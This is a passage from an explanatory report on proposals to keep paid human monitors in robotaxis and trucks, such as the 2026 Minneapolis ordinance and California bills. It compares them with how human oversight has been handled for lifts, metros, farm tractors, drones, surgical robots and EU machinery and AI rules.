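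Lawmakers can narrow that gap by making named executives criminally liable for hiding or knowingly ignoring a danger, as Britain has begun to do. The gap remains when nobody behaved badly enough to deserve prison. A monitor in the driver's seat would give the victim's family someone to accuse, but that person would deserve prison only if they could have prevented the crash and recklessly failed to try.

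## Proposals to keep a paid person on board, and the reasons given

In October 2026, Minneapolis came close to requiring a person in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. The council members who wrote the ordinance called it Workers Drive Minneapolis and talked about rideshare drivers' jobs at least as much as about crashes. Unions have pressed for similar rules for trucks and delivery vehicles in several states. Speeches, bills and veto letters from these disputes give some idea of each side's reasons, although politicians may choose the ones they expect to persuade people.

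### The Minneapolis ordinance

Waymo began testing a handful of cars in Minneapolis in November 2025, each with a driver. That month, council member Robin Wonsley told constituents in *Ward 2 Updates* (2025) that the city had spent years catching up on worker protections after Uber and Lyft arrived. She said she didn't intend to repeat that mistake and promised to put "labor, community, and accountability first".

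Wonsley's ordinance would have required robotaxi companies to get a city licence and put a licensed driver in each car, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The driver would have earned at least the minimum wage, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). The rule would not have taken effect until October 2027, a delay that Wonsley said would let the council adjust it as members learned more about safety and jobs.

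Wonsley wanted to protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers, according to a Star Tribune story republished by the trade magazine Mass Transit. One of them, Abdurshad Mohammed, said at a public hearing that his earnings paid for his family's groceries, petrol and rent. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) also reports safety concerns. Wonsley mentioned Waymo cars that had blocked first responders and passed stopped school buses. Phoenix Stremski said her Tesla had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch at roadworks, but a driver must supervise that car, so her experience is weak evidence about Waymo's.

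Other speakers wanted the cars. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said drivers sometimes cancelled his rides suddenly, and he wondered whether his disability was the reason. Waymo said Minnesota chapters of the National Federation of the Blind, the Epilepsy Foundation and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, among others, supported its arrival (CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*).

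The council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against it, complained that those who wrote it had refused to wait for a full research report on safety and job losses, which council staff were preparing and which was due that month.

Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. He called it a "backdoor ban" and compared the monitors to lift operators. In his veto letter, he said the council had ignored practical matters such as emergency response, traffic enforcement, insurance and kerb use. He also mentioned disabled people whose drivers had cancelled on them, passengers' fear of assault, and parents who wanted a driverless car to take their children to school.

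MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that seven members voted to override the veto on 15 October, two short of the nine needed. Wonsley promised to try again. Neighbouring St. Paul voted that week to study driverless cars before writing any rules, and its council president did not rule out requiring monitors.

The veto did not settle whether Waymo may carry passengers in Minneapolis without a driver. Minnesota has no specific law on autonomous vehicles, and most of its traffic laws assume that a driver can answer to the police. Some council members think companies are therefore free to operate, but State Senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting a statewide bill, thinks they are not.

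The ordinance's sponsors seem to have cared most about jobs. They named it after workers and did not wait for the staff report. The terms supporters described did not include training in supervision, limits on hours or attention tracking, although the takeover experiments suggest that a person needs this kind of help to stay alert. In FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*, Wonsley describes protecting workers as the basis of the ordinance. She may have been just as sincere about safety, but a council mainly worried about crashes would probably have specified what the monitor had to be able to do.

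### Trucks, deliveries and other cities

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck and delivery drivers, had already campaigned for a similar rule in California. It sponsored AB 316, a 2023 bill that would have required a trained person aboard any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more. The bill would also have required the DMV to report, after some years of testing, on how the trucks had affected safety and employment, so legislators could have objected to job losses even if the trucks had a perfect safety record.

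Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the DMV already had the authority to regulate heavy vehicles. He told the state's labour agency to study the effects on employment, which suggests that he too saw jobs as part of the dispute. He vetoed a second version, AB 2286, the following year. A third bill, AB 33, dropped the weight threshold and applied to deliveries to homes and businesses.

| Place and measure | Vehicles | Duty | Main reasons given | Outcome |
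|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 316 (2023) | 10,001 pounds or more | Trained operator aboard | Safety of heavy vehicles, jobs | Passed 69–4 and 36–2, then vetoed |
| California, AB 2286 (2024) | 10,001 pounds or more | Trained operator aboard | Safety of heavy vehicles, jobs | Passed both houses, then vetoed |
| California, AB 33 (2025–26) | Vehicles delivering goods to homes or businesses | Operator aboard | Delivery jobs, safety | Did not become law |
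| Texas (2025) | Autonomous trucks | Operator aboard | Road safety, jobs | Not passed; a state permit law passed instead |
| Boston (2025) | Autonomous vehicles | Operator aboard, and a city study | Jobs, safety on old streets | Not in force by October 2026 |
| Minnesota, HF 4216 and SF 4381 (2026) | Commercial vehicles carrying passengers or goods | Operator aboard who can intervene | Safety, jobs | Not passed |
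| Minneapolis (2026) | Robotaxis | Paid, licensed monitor in the driver's seat | Rideshare jobs, safety | Passed 7–6, then vetoed; override failed |

Minnesota's bills dealt with employment most directly. The House bill would have set up an advisory board to commission independent research on how many drivers would lose work and how they could find new jobs. The Minnesota Senate's *SF 4381 Summary* also describes a board that would advise on each permit. But every permit would have required a person in the vehicle, whatever the board found.

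Proposals for on-board operators have also appeared in Nevada, Delaware, New York and Florida. The effect of such a bill depends on existing law. Texas, Nevada and Florida already allow driverless vehicles, so unions there have to win a new restriction that companies will fight. Where the law still requires a driver, unions only have to stop a bill that would remove the requirement.

In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to expand the use of automated vehicles beyond New York City (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Unions had opposed the proposal. Massachusetts does not allow driverless cars, but legislators are considering whether to change that. Teamsters Local 25 and other unions gathered outside a Cambridge city council hearing in October with signs reading "Say no to Waymo" (Boston 25 News, *Rideshare union speaks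 out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge*, 2026).

### The case that supporters make

Most drivers who spoke in Minneapolis said they had bought cars and built their lives around this work, and that a large company was about to take it away. Jamal Osman, the council's vice president, added that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley" (MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026)). Uber and Lyft are also Californian companies and already keep part of each fare, so the local loss would be the driver's share, which is still a large loss for a family that depends on it.

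Requiring a person in every car also preserves a workforce that can organise and bargain. Minneapolis had earlier pushed for a measure that led the state to set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*, but minimum pay doesn't help drivers who have no trips. The requirement gives the city bargaining power too, because a company that wants it lifted has to offer something in return. Wonsley called the ordinance "a starting place", which makes sense if she expected to bargain.

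Some drivers argue that passengers need a person for reasons unrelated to driving. Abdullahi Abshair, a member of a union committee organising rideshare drivers, said he had taken drunk passengers home safely, carried groceries for elderly ones and listened to people who were sad. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* quotes him from a local news site. The ordinance's reported terms did not require a monitor to provide any of these services. Some passengers would rather have nobody else in the car because they have had bad experiences with drivers. A company could serve both groups by sending a helper only when a passenger asks for one.

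The safety argument for keeping a person on board is stronger for heavy trucks than for robotaxis. A fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, 16 times as much as a 5,000-pound car, so at the same speed it carries 16 times as much energy into a crash. Driverless trucks also have no crash record comparable to Waymo's.

Even a company with no interest in protecting drivers' jobs may want someone aboard. In May 2025, soon after Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said the person was only an observer and its system could operate safely without one.

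Caution about a truck with a short record is reasonable, but the argument for it weakens as the record grows. A person who watches a reliable truck for hours is also prone to complacency. A rule based on caution should therefore expire or be reviewed once there is enough evidence. AB 316's report could have served as that review, although it would have covered jobs as well as safety.

### What a monitor adds to the cost of a ride

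The minimum wage in Minneapolis is a little over $16 an hour. If payroll taxes and insurance bring the cost of a monitor to $20 an hour, and a robotaxi runs 16 hours a day, the monitors for one car cost $320 a day. The cost per ride depends on how many rides the car gives that day.

A speaker at the Minneapolis hearing said Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week, and Rogelberg puts its fleet at about 4,000 cars, which works out to about 125 rides a week per car, or 18 a day. Some of those cars are testing or waiting for repairs, so a car in full service probably gives more rides than that.

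| Rides per hour | Monitor's cost per ride | Share of a $20 fare |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (the fleet average, over 16 hours) | $18 | 90% |
| 2 | $10 | 50% |
| 3 | About $7 | 33% |

A remote assistant on the same pay who looked after 43 cars would cost about 47 cents per car per hour, or around 42 cents a ride even at the lowest number of rides per hour in the table.

A monitored robotaxi has to pay for a monitor, much as an Uber ride has to pay for a driver, but it also needs sensors, a depot and remote staff. Lower insurance costs would offset some of this extra expense, but they would have to save several dollars a ride to offset all of it. A robotaxi company could hardly undercut Uber and Lyft with those costs, which seems to be what Wonsley meant when she said the rule would keep a level playing field.

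### A ban by another name?

Waymo called the ordinance "a de facto ban". Wonsley denied this, and in a narrow sense she was right, because any company could have carried passengers if it paid for monitors. Waymo already pays people to sit in its test cars. But the rule would have forbidden driverless operation, which is the service Waymo sells, and using monitors instead would have been expensive. Aisha Chughtai, who voted for the ordinance, had earlier said she would support an outright ban, according to Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*.

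A company might still have operated at a loss to establish itself, hoping that a later council would drop the rule. But Waymo had little reason to, because it could operate without monitors in 15 other cities.

Opponents also say that delay will mean more road deaths. Waymo said in its statement on the ordinance that crashes killed nearly 500 people in Minnesota in 2024. A fleet of 200 robotaxis could have prevented very few of those deaths. Waymo's average car drives a little over 4,000 miles a month, so 200 of them would cover about 10 million miles a year. If they replaced the same number of human-driven miles, and if the company's results held in a city with Minnesota's winters, there would be about 31 fewer injury crashes each year. At the rate the Insurance Institute found for human drivers, 10 million miles would bring about 0.2 fatal crashes, so even a fleet that never had a fatal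 crash would prevent only one every four or five years.

Thirty-one injury crashes a year is still a substantial harm to weigh against the drivers' jobs, but that figure applies only if the rule keeps Waymo out of the city. If Waymo came and paid for monitors, its cars would still do nearly all of the driving, and the city would get most of the reduction in crashes, at least if the monitors seldom took the wheel. So to blame the rule for all thirty-one crashes, Waymo must also show that it amounts to a ban, which it probably does, judging by the wage figures.

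The effect on disabled passengers is mixed. Salisbury's trouble comes from drivers who can cancel. The company's software, not the monitor, would assign trips, so even a monitored robotaxi might be more reliable for him than Uber. The monitor could still object to a guide dog at the kerb, but the company could discipline an employee who did.

The higher fare might be a bigger problem for people with little money and no other way to travel. But wheelchair users might benefit a good deal from having a person who could work a ramp and secure the chair. However, a monitor who had to stay within reach of the controls might not be free to get out and help.

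### If the cars never crashed

Only some of the reasons for having a person aboard would disappear if a company could prove that its cars would never hit anyone.

| Reason for the person | Would it survive? | Must the person sit at the controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent crashes | No | Yes |
| Guard against an unproven heavy truck | No | Yes |
| Move a stalled car out of the way | Yes, if the car could still stall | Yes, or nearby |
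| Keep drivers in paid work | Yes | No |
| Give workers and the city bargaining power | Yes | No |
| Help passengers | Yes | No |

Perfect safety would make the argument about jobs more urgent, because companies could expand faster and replace drivers sooner. This helps explain why crash figures did little to change the drivers' position in Minneapolis. At the Cambridge gathering, rideshare driver Prisell Polanco said AI should be used to help people do their jobs better, "not to replace us", an objection Waymo could not answer with a lower crash rate.

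Supporters' best safety argument is that a monitor could drive a stalled car out of an ambulance's path within seconds, while a technician has to travel to it. A monitor in every Waymo during San Francisco's power cut would probably have cleared most of the blocked junctions without waiting for remote staff. But paying someone to sit in every car all year is an expensive way to prepare for rare events like that. Technicians posted around the city could deal with ordinary breakdowns for much less, although they might not cope with hundreds at once.

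### Protecting drivers without a monitor

The other reasons that still hold don't require anyone at the controls, so a city could try to address them in other ways. Washington, D.C., considered several in a 2026 bill that would have ended its requirement for a driver. The final version would have capped robotaxis at 200 per company and 800 overall, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. It would also have given rideshare drivers and robotaxi depot workers the right to organise. An earlier version included a tax of 15 cents a mile, partly to train drivers for other work (Ibrahim, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*).

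A cap limits how many jobs can disappear. Suppose 800 cars each gave 125 rides a week, or 100,000 rides in total. If every ride replaced one by a human driver who would have completed two an hour, drivers would lose 50,000 hours of work a week, equal to 1,250 full-time jobs. The loss would be smaller if some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. The cap would also limit the reduction in crashes, and companies would press the council to raise it.

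The right to organise would help the remaining drivers bargain over pay, but it wouldn't stop their numbers from falling. It may be worth more to the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, because a robotaxi company can't operate without them.

Paying drivers who lose their work could help them more directly than requiring monitors. At $20 an hour, a year's full-time pay is $41,600, so paying 1,250 people for a year would cost about $52 million. The city would only have to do this once for each lost job, whereas monitors for 800 cars would cost about $93 million every year.

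The tax in the earlier D.C. bill would not have raised nearly enough for this. Eight hundred cars, each driving a little over 4,000 miles a month, would bring in about $6 million a year and take more than eight years to raise the $52 million. A council that wanted to replace drivers' incomes would need a higher tax or a large upfront payment. It would also have to decide who qualified, which is difficult when many people drive part-time and some would have stopped anyway.

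Unions and drivers have asked for some of these measures. The petition *Protect Minneapolis immigrant workers from Waymo job losses* called for job guarantees, retraining and safety nets. In FOX 9's *Waymo driverless cars in Minneapolis*, Melissa Hysing, legislative director of the Minnesota AFL-CIO union federation, suggested job-transition programmes.

Despite the concessions in Washington, the bill died in committee on 12 November in a 3–3 vote. Zachary Parker, who voted against it, said he supported autonomous vehicles but doubted that the new jobs and benefits would reach the people who stood to lose out. Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, mentioned safety and said the city "cannot be a guinea pig". Jaime Contreras of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU wanted more time to get the right protections for workers.

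The vote can't show whether a cap or transition pay would work, because the city never tried either. Opponents also had little reason to compromise, because they could keep the existing driver requirement by voting no.

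## Human oversight of lifts, trains, tractors, drones and surgical robots

When Jacob Frey vetoed the Minneapolis ordinance, he compared robotaxi monitors to lift operators. Lift operators disappeared only after automatic lifts had existed for about half a century. Similar disputes over other machines have had varying outcomes. Some metro trains run with no staff aboard, while California still requires an operator at the controls of a tractor that can steer itself through a field.

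### Lifts and the strike of 1945

An early lift operator moved the lift with a lever, tried to stop it level with the floor, and opened and closed the doors. The job was partly a safety measure, but hand operation had its own dangers. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) described passengers who jumped into a moving lift and were hurt when the operator had no time to stop. Manufacturers added doors with safety bumpers and automatic stopping, and by 1900 they had a lift that needed no operator. But passengers would step in, see nobody at the controls and walk out.

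New York's lift operators went on strike in September 1945, and office workers could not reach their desks. In the popular account, this led building owners to do without operators. The chronology in historian Joshua Freeman's *Working Class New York* lists the strike as having tied up Manhattan. On the strike's fifth day, with thousands of people still unable to work, the War Labor Board persuaded the strikers and the owners to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

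But the strike did not end the job quickly. In a 1963 news report republished by Realtime1960s, union president Thomas Shortman estimated that New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950. By 1963, there were 10,000, and Shortman expected the job to vanish from the city within a decade. Strikers had also stopped lifts before 1945. The United Press Association's 1937 report *Left in the Lift* describes a strike that halted lifts in a 42-storey building and spread to 17 smaller ones, a year after a much larger building workers' strike. By 1945, owners had therefore known for at least nine years that operators could shut their buildings, and most had kept employing them.

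Technology explains the timing at least as well. The simplest push-button lifts answered only one call at a time, which was good enough for a small block of flats but not for an office tower in the morning rush. Around 1950, the manufacturer Otis began selling controls that could run a bank of lifts in a busy building without attendants. The strike may still have encouraged owners to buy them, since replacing lifts takes years and a decision made in 1945 might not have eliminated any jobs until the 1950s.

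Unions argued for keeping lift operators. In a 1953 newspaper clipping collected by Pessimists Archive, the president of a union local with 4,000 members called operators "a safety and protective factor" and said they could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders. He also told tenants that automatic lifts wouldn't lower their rent. Ten years later, some women in New York waited for a group rather than board an empty lift, although the police had no figures showing that crime had risen. Some newer buildings put television cameras in their lifts.

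By then, these arguments were about crime, because machinery already did most of the operator's work of preventing accidents. Interlocks kept the lift from moving with its doors open, and brakes gripped the rails if it fell too fast. An operator could still comfort a frightened passenger or deter a thief, but owners decided this was not worth a wage. Passengers still had an alarm button and, later, a telephone or intercom.

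### Driverless metros and two-person freight crews

Metro engineers use "grades of automation" to describe what staff still do on a train. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, while a driver closes the doors, starts the train and handles emergencies. At grade 4, no staff need to be on board. Staff in a control room watch the line, talk to passengers over an intercom and send someone out if a train breaks down.

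The French city of Lille opened a grade 4 metro in 1983. The line was new and had glass doors along the platforms to keep passengers from falling onto the track. Paris later converted an old line, Line 1, which dates from 1900. Its transport operator, RATP, fitted platform doors and replaced the driven trains with automatic ones over about a year, ending in 2012. It moved the drivers to other work. By 2018, according to the public transport association UITP, 42 cities had automated lines, with a combined length of about 1,000 kilometres.

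Driverless metros have had accidents too. In 1993, a train in Osaka failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019, a broken wire stopped the reversing command from reaching the motors of a train in Yokohama, so it set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers. The operator put drivers back on its trains until it had fixed the fault. Such crashes are rare, but the overall record can't show how much safety comes from removing the driver, because platform doors prevent falls and suicides no matter who drives the train.

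Most American freight trains still carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who looks after the train and its paperwork, sets switches by hand and walks back to find the fault when something breaks. In April 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. The rule exempted some operations and let railways apply to use a smaller crew if they submitted a risk assessment. Rail unions had campaigned for the rule, and several railways and their trade association challenged it in court.

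Neither side had much safety evidence. Supporters of two-person crews pointed to Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where 47 people died in 2013 after a lone engineer parked an oil train on a slope overnight with too few handbrakes applied. But Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster. When the FRA first proposed a crew rule in 2016, it admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It dropped the proposal in 2019 and tried to block state crew laws, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2021. The agency reached opposite conclusions under different administrations without much new evidence about crashes.

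Railways argued that technology had taken over part of the second crew member's job. Positive train control, which American railways finished installing in 2020 on the lines where Congress required it, brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal, go too fast or enter a work zone. It doesn't find a leaking brake hose or split a train that is blocking a level crossing so that an ambulance can get through. Somebody has to do those jobs on foot, along a train that can be more than a mile long.

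Freight trains can run without anyone aboard on a suitable line. The mining company Rio Tinto has run them this way since 2018 on its private railway in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The railway has few level crossings, the company owns both the track and the ore, and it did not need other railways to agree. An American freight train crosses public roads thousands of times on a long journey, so it has more in common with a robotaxi than the Pilbara trains do.

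### California's driverless tractors

Tractors have been steering themselves along rows by satellite for years, usually with a person in the cab. In California, a workplace safety rule from the 1970s, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, requires all self-propelled equipment to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. Machines guided by a furrow at no more than two miles per hour are exempt if the operator walks within ten feet of the controls and can see both the machine's path and any workers nearby.

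The rule aimed to prevent rollovers and to stop people jumping off moving tractors, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse. A driverless tractor removes some of those dangers because no one is riding it. But it adds another, because it could fail to notice a person crouching between the vines, and no operator would be there to see them.

Manufacturers and growers have tried twice to change the rule. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned first, and the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board turned it down in 2019 after Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces workplace safety, found little research on the machines. Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, petitioned in December 2021. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* sets out Monarch's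 plan:

- Up to 500 hours, or one year, of operation with a person on the tractor at all times.
- Another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody aboard but a remote operator on site who receives an alert whenever the tractor detects an obstacle.
- No injuries, accidents or close calls in either stage.
- Emergency stop buttons on the sides and rear, warning signs at field entrances, and a full stop before anyone comes within seven feet.

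The board's staff recommended an advisory committee to work out the details, but Cal/OSHA recommended refusal because there was too little data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board refused by 4 votes to 3 on 16 June 2022, according to the Far West Equipment Dealers Association (2022), which supported Monarch. Agri-Pulse reported that several members also objected that Monarch's trial had not involved farmworkers' unions.

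Cal/OSHA was right that there was too little data, and Monarch's 1,000 hours would not have been enough. By the rule of three, 500 driverless hours without an injury would show only that the tractor injures someone fewer than six times per 1,000 hours. If a human driver worked 1,000 hours a year and hurt somebody once in 20 years (both figures are invented), showing that a driverless tractor does better would take 60,000 hours without an injury, or a year's work by 60 tractors. Close calls are more common than injuries, so counting them would give useful results sooner, but only if somebody was there to record them.

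The hours would probably be hard to collect. Agri-Pulse reported that the board's chair at the time, David Thomas, doubted that anyone had safety records for such machines working around people, and that member Laura Stock expected companies to underreport incidents. Labour representatives thought data from the Midwest would not be enough, because its large row-crop fields differ from California's farms. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on a later advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that unions wanted data from Californian workplaces, "and that data cannot be collected under existing law".

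Miiller overstates the problem a little, because California can grant a company a temporary variance to run a trial under conditions. Companies can also collect data with an operator aboard by recording each time that person has to step in, as robotaxi companies did at first. But a variance requires a long case-by-case review, and only Monarch had obtained one by the time the committee finished its meetings. In November 2025, Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers, so the board can't expect much more data from the trial it was waiting for.

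The committee met three times and found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, partly because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Cal/OSHA staff then offered the board four options. The board could allow only light, slow machines near workers, require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, approve each machine before sale, or leave the rule alone. Growers and manufacturers mostly disliked the first three as slow and too cautious, while union representatives wanted better records of accidents and near misses first. As of late August 2026, the board had not begun formal rulemaking.

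Driverless machines already work in some Californian fields. Cal/OSHA said in a memo that they may operate where no worker is in the danger zone. At Hopland in Mendocino County, six robots weighing about 900 pounds each drive through 200 acres of vineyard at night, using ultraviolet light to kill mildew. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks they meet this condition, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that. The commissioner also says that a person in the field controls the equipment.

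The state has thus begun to allow driverless work where nobody can be hit, which seems sensible. But a company that runs its machine at night in an empty vineyard learns very little about how the machine behaves near people, which is what the board wants to know. Robotaxi companies got past the same problem through the DMV's staged permits, which have no equivalent for farm machines.

### Drones flown out of sight

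In the United States, the pilot of a commercial drone or a chain of observers must keep the aircraft in sight throughout the flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* by the Washington think tank CSIS. This allows a person to see another aircraft coming and steer away from it. Without a waiver, a company delivering parcels across a city would need an observer every mile or so.

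In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Two roles would replace the pilot, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

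A coordinator could not fly the drone by hand. The proposal, as quoted by the trade publication DroneXL (2025), rules out joysticks and allows buttons or touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading. The FAA might also let one coordinator supervise several drones. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only where the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If that is right, some drones could fly with nobody watching them, though the fact sheet lists both jobs as requirements for higher-risk operations.

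This resembles remote assistance for a robotaxi. The FAA also proposes to move responsibility "from individuals to organizations", on the grounds that the system now controls the aircraft instead of a person. That would settle in advance who is responsible, which courts have to decide after a robotaxi crash. The company would have to make sure its staff were competent, and no one could blame a pilot because there wouldn't be one.

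More than 3,000 people and organisations commented on the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for drones. Many drone operators objected to losing manual control, which they called a safety backstop, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Some of them also had a commercial interest, because they employ skilled pilots and would have to change how they work. Manual control helps if the automation fails while the video link still works, but if the link fails, the drone has to rely on its automation.

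The strongest opposition to the proposed rule's right-of-way provisions came from helicopter, balloon and crop-spraying groups. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, but in some areas a pilot whose aircraft does not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. The groups replied that their pilots might be unable to see a small drone in time, and that the drones would not be allowed to use the standard aviation broadcast that could warn them. The FAA reopened comments on this point in January 2026.

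The available record is promising but small. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that participants in an FAA trial programme flew more than 48,000 flights beyond the operator's sight. Even if none of those flights had hurt anyone, they would only show that injuries occur on fewer than about one flight in 16,000. A busy delivery company could make 16,000 flights in a few weeks.

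The FAA's Part 108 drone rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule had been with White House reviewers since July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA continued to approve long flights individually. *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (RTTNews, 2026) reported one such approval, for a flight from the Louisiana coast to a Shell oil platform. An offshore route is a good place to start such flights because it has few people below and little other traffic.

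### Surgical robots

The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, has hardly any autonomy. The surgeon moves controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient copy those movements on a smaller scale. American regulators cleared it for general abdominal surgery in 2000.

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for surgical robots that resembles the one for cars. At Level 1, the robot assists while the surgeon stays in continuous control. At Level 2, it carries out a particular task that the surgeon has started. At Level 3, it can propose a plan and, once the surgeon approves it, carry it out under supervision. Level 4 robots would make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and Level 5 robots would need no human. A 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* classified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and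 2023. It put 86 per cent of them at Level 1 and none above Level 3.

AquaBeam, a robot that treats an enlarged prostate, is an example of supervision at the higher of these levels. The surgeon marks the tissue to be removed on an ultrasound image, then holds down a foot pedal while a robotic water jet cuts along that outline. Releasing the pedal stops the jet. Robots that cut bone for artificial joints work similarly, following a plan made on a scan. The surgeon makes the important decision before the cutting starts and has time to check it.

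A surgeon overseeing a robot has to be able to stop it, and also to finish the operation by hand if it stops partway through. But a surgeon who has watched the robot do a hundred operations may have had little recent practice. The process operators Bainbridge described had the same problem, and hospitals can reduce it by having surgeons do some operations themselves.

The safety record of surgical robots is little help in deciding whether the surgeon could leave. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports of adverse events with these robots in FDA records for 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Most of the reports concerned device malfunctions, and many did not establish whether the robot caused the harm. Almost all of them also involved robots under a surgeon's direct control, so they don't show how an autonomous robot would perform.

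Researchers have tested more autonomy in surgical robots than regulators have cleared. In 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs had been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Surgical robots have not caused a public fight over jobs like those over drivers and conductors, because the cleared machines are tools that hospitals buy for surgeons to use.

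### Factory robots and the European rules

Robots in factories and warehouses used to work inside cages, but a mobile robot that carries shelves among people can't. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which was written to apply from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function". This function lets a person watch the machine from a distance, though not continuously, and give it a few orders.

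The supervisor may start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. These commands must not work unless the supervisor can see the area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must alert the supervisor to present or approaching dangers that need a person's attention. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not run.

Suppose a warehouse robot finds a fallen box in an aisle. It stops and alerts the supervisor, who checks the camera, sees nobody nearby and moves the robot back to a loading bay. In the meantime, the robot's own sensors must keep it from hitting anyone. The regulation therefore gives the supervisor a task that a person can do, and does not rely on them to prevent a collision at the last second.

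The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with oversight more broadly. Article 14 requires the maker of a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
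- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, how autonomous the system is and where it is used.

The second item describes a real problem, but Volvo's test-track experiments suggested that awareness alone may do little to reduce it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a maker could formally comply by providing a stop button and a good manual, unless the authorities ask for evidence that people use the button in time.

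These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by safety laws. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, The National Law Review reported that month.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most driverless cars. The AI Act leaves vehicles that need EU type-approval, the official check of a design before sale, to the type-approval laws. The Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The same arrangement covers trains, farm tractors and many aircraft. The Machinery Regulation also excludes type-approved road vehicles. Article 14 therefore does not require a European robotaxi to have a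 stop button, although vehicle rules may.

### What the withdrawn operators had in common

Lifts and metros began running without operators in places where little could get in the way. The robots in Hopland work in an almost empty field, and the Pilbara trains cross a near-desert. The table compares these settings with a city street.

| Machine | What can get in its way | What happens if it stops | How people reach someone |
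|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Almost nothing once the doors close | Passengers wait inside | Alarm button or intercom |
| Metro with platform doors | Very little | Passengers wait, and the trains behind stop | Intercom and station staff |
| Tractor in an empty field | Animals, or a person who should not be there | Work stops | Usually no one needs to |
| Delivery drone | Other aircraft, birds and wires | It must hover, go back or land | A telephone call to the operator |
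| Surgical robot | The patient's body moves and bleeds | A surgeon has to finish | The surgeon is in the room |
| Robotaxi | Anyone using the street | It may block traffic or an ambulance | Voice link, or a telephone line for officials |

A machine that can stop safely needs less judgement. Suppose a machine estimates a probability *p* that carrying on will cause a collision with harm *H*, and stopping would do harm *S*. It should stop if *pH* is greater than *S*, which means *p* is greater than *S*/*H*. For a lift, *S* is close to zero, so simple controls can stop the car at the slightest sign of danger.

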